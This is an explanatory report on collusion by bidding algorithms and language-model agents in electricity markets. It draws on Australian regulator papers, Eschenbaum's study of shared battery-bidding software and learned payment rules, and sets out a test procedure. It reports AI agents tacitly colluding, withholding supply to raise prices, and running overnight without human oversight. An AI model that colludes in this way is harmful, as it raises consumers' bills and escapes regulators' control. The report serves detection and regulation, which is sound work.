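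When both grid prices rose by 7 cents after training, the simpler algorithm did worse than random bidding, while the language model performed much as before. The language model had an advantage because its instructions included the new prices. Still, a mechanism that looks safe because its agents adapt slowly may not stay safe when households install better software.

Having sellers use different software doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which doesn't concern electricity, found that sellers using different language models were sometimes at least as prone to collude as sellers using the same one.

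### Shared bidding software in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the rules of the country's National Electricity Market. Its staff wrote *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a paper on learning algorithms, in July 2024, but it became public only in September 2025, according to McArdle (2025) in *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*. The paper is an analysis of risks, with no experiment and no estimate of how much collusion exists.

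The staff argue that the market has become more vulnerable. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80 per cent of its power in 2023. Since 2021 the market has settled every five minutes instead of every 30, so competitors face each other 288 times a day instead of 48. They can also work out a good deal about each other's plans from published data. However, many generators sell power in advance under contracts, which reduces what they gain from a high price on the day.

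To illustrate collusion, the paper has generators withhold 10 per cent of the power in their seven cheapest price bands, which raises the market price. The effect of such a cut depends on spare capacity. In the neighbourhood, A, B and C can supply 12 kWh and the households need 10, so the price would stay at 20 cents if each withheld 10 per cent. If each withheld slightly more than a sixth, the households would need imports and the price would rise to 30 cents.

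RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* presented home batteries as a possible remedy for collusion. The paper makes the broader, more cautious point that collusion is less profitable when consumers respond to prices. It gives batteries as one way to respond but doesn't quantify their effect. Suppose home batteries in the neighbourhood could supply 2 kWh at 22 cents. Withholding a sixth would then raise the price only to 22 cents, and the three suppliers would have to withhold more than a third to reach 30. But this protection depends on who controls the batteries. If the software that bids for C also runs the batteries, it can withhold their supply too.

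Evidence from the Australian market suggests this concern is realistic. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied large batteries whose owners leave the bidding to outside software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, controlled two-thirds of the capacity for which the provider was known. Eschenbaum recalculated the market for individual five-minute periods as if one battery had offered power that it had actually priced too high to sell. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales when those sales would have reduced the profits of rivals that used the same software.

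The pattern appeared only when one provider ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity with offers near the market price. None of 500 comparison groups of similar batteries with different providers explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year. The finding depends on an estimate of what stored energy was worth to each battery at the time, and it doesn't show how the software arrived at its offers or whether anybody intended the result. Fluence argues that bidding systems in this market work quite differently from pricing algorithms in other industries, and attributes faster rebidding to faster and more weather-dependent equipment.

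The two Australian sources also differ on the price rule. AEMC staff think a uniform price carries less risk of collusion than paying each generator its own offer. Eschenbaum cites Natalia Fabra's finding that repeated uniform-price auctions can make collusion easier because they weaken the incentive to undercut.

### Payment rules designed by neural networks

Instead of testing a rule that somebody has already written, a designer can let a computer search for one. In this approach, a neural network takes in the agents' reports and produces the schedule and payments. The designer trains it on many simulated markets to achieve a goal, such as high welfare or a low bill, while penalising the gain from lying. That gain, called regret, is

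regretᵢ = max over rᵢ of Uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

The best-known example is RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues published in 2019 for auctions in general. Its training alternates between searching for each agent's most profitable lie under the current rule and changing the rule to make those lies less profitable.

To see the trade-off, suppose the neighbourhood's operator pays each supplier its uniform-price payment plus an adjustable share k of the difference between that and its VCG payment.

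| k | Largest gain from a lone lie (cents) | Bill with honest reports (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 230 |
| 1 | 0 | 260 |

A neural network adjusts thousands of numbers instead of one and may find better compromises. But its regret is only measured, while VCG's is proven to be zero, and the search used to measure it may miss the most profitable lie. At k = 0, for example, C gains almost 20 cents by offering just under 30, but a search that tries only 20, 25 and 35 cents would report a gain of 10. Averages can also hide rare opportunities. An average regret of 0.1 cents over 1,000 evenings could mean a gain of a dollar on one of them, and bidding software can monitor the market until that opportunity arises.

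In energy, Eschenbaum and Greber used closely related methods but trained the battery agents and left the price rule fixed. To measure regret, they froze all the agents except one and retrained that one against the rest. None could lower its costs by more than a cent a day on average. They suggest that a platform could eventually learn its own price rule, within limits on tariffs and with a balanced budget.

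### A test procedure

An operator can combine these methods in a simulator before it adopts a mechanism:

1. Run the market with honest reports and record the schedule, prices and payments. If this result is already poor, better incentives won't repair it.
2. Find each agent's best lone deviation, including false capacities and baselines as well as false costs. A gain means that the payment rule itself rewards lying.
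3. Search for joint deviations, starting with agents that share an owner or a software provider. If groups gain where no lone agent does, proving truthfulness for each agent won't solve the problem. The operator may need core payments, more competitors or closer monitoring.
4. Train learning agents from several starting points, including honesty and the best joint deviation. Then retrain one agent at a time against the others. If it gains, the first round of training hadn't finished. If nobody gains but prices are high, force a deviation and watch the response, to see whether the cause is market power or tacit collusion.
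5. Take a line out of service, remove a supplier or change the grid's prices, and repeat the earlier steps. Gains that appear only now call for protection in those conditions, such as a cap on offers behind a full line.
6. Compare the true cost of each schedule with the honest one, and record separately how much money has moved between agents. A large transfer with no waste is a question of fairness, while waste leaves the agents as a group worse off.

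The combined market of two neighbourhoods, with a uniform price, shows why one step can't replace another.

| | Price (cents) | Gain to each liar (cents) | Rise in households' bill (cents) | Waste (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 20 | | | |
| One C offers at 29 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Cs offer at 29 | 29 | 18 | 180 | 0 |
| Cable out, one C offers at 29 | 29 on its side | 18 | 90 | 0 |
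| Cable out, one B offers at 29 | 29 on its side | 6 | 90 | 12 |

Testing only the lone deviation in the second row would find no problem with this market, but the joint deviation and the broken cable each reveal one.

Learned prices should also be compared with reference points. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power systems, provides three for competing generators: honest offers, the largest permitted mark-up, and a mark-up halfway between. It also helps to run the same learners under a rule where lying is known to be profitable, such as paying suppliers their reported costs. If they don't learn to lie under that rule, their honesty under another rule is little evidence that the other rule discourages lying.

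The number of training runs matters too. If none of 20 independent runs ends in collusion, the true share of colluding runs could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With only three such runs, the number Pan and colleagues used in most of their markets, it could be as high as 63 per cent.

### What regulators propose

Software that is already trading is harder for regulators to test. AEMC staff cite the objection that nobody can ask firms to reset and retrain their algorithms just to check for collusion. Monitoring offers is also laborious, since the Australian market received more than a million in October 2021 alone. The staff suggest that offers could be marked to show whether software made them, and discuss a proposal to require generators to tell the competition authority about the AI they plan to use. They also want the market to publish no more information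 than efficient bidding requires, for example by delaying the release of past offers.

Bidding software may sometimes run without human supervision. Australian rules require generators to have staff available at all times to respond to the operator's instructions, but AEMC staff had heard that some firms with bidding software have no trader on duty overnight. They mainly recommend forming a working group with the competition authority and the energy regulator. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* reports that the expert panel behind the Nelson review, a later study of the Australian market, also wants these bodies to jointly develop rule changes on rebidding and algorithms.

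Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has consulted on good practice guidance for AI assurance, the checks and evidence that show whether a system works as it should (Ofgem, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*). It also invites companies to test real or hypothetical uses of AI against its existing guidance. At a July 2026 session on investment decisions, participants agreed that people must remain accountable for decisions, that firms should keep a record of how AI produced its advice, and that riskier uses need closer checks (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2026). The participants' views aren't Ofgem policy.

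Those principles don't transfer easily to bidding. A person can review a proposal to build a substation, but not a new offer every five minutes. Records would help an investigator reconstruct what data the software had and what it did. But when the harm comes from how several firms' programs respond to one another, each offer may look reasonable on its own. A regulator would need to test the programs together to find such harm.
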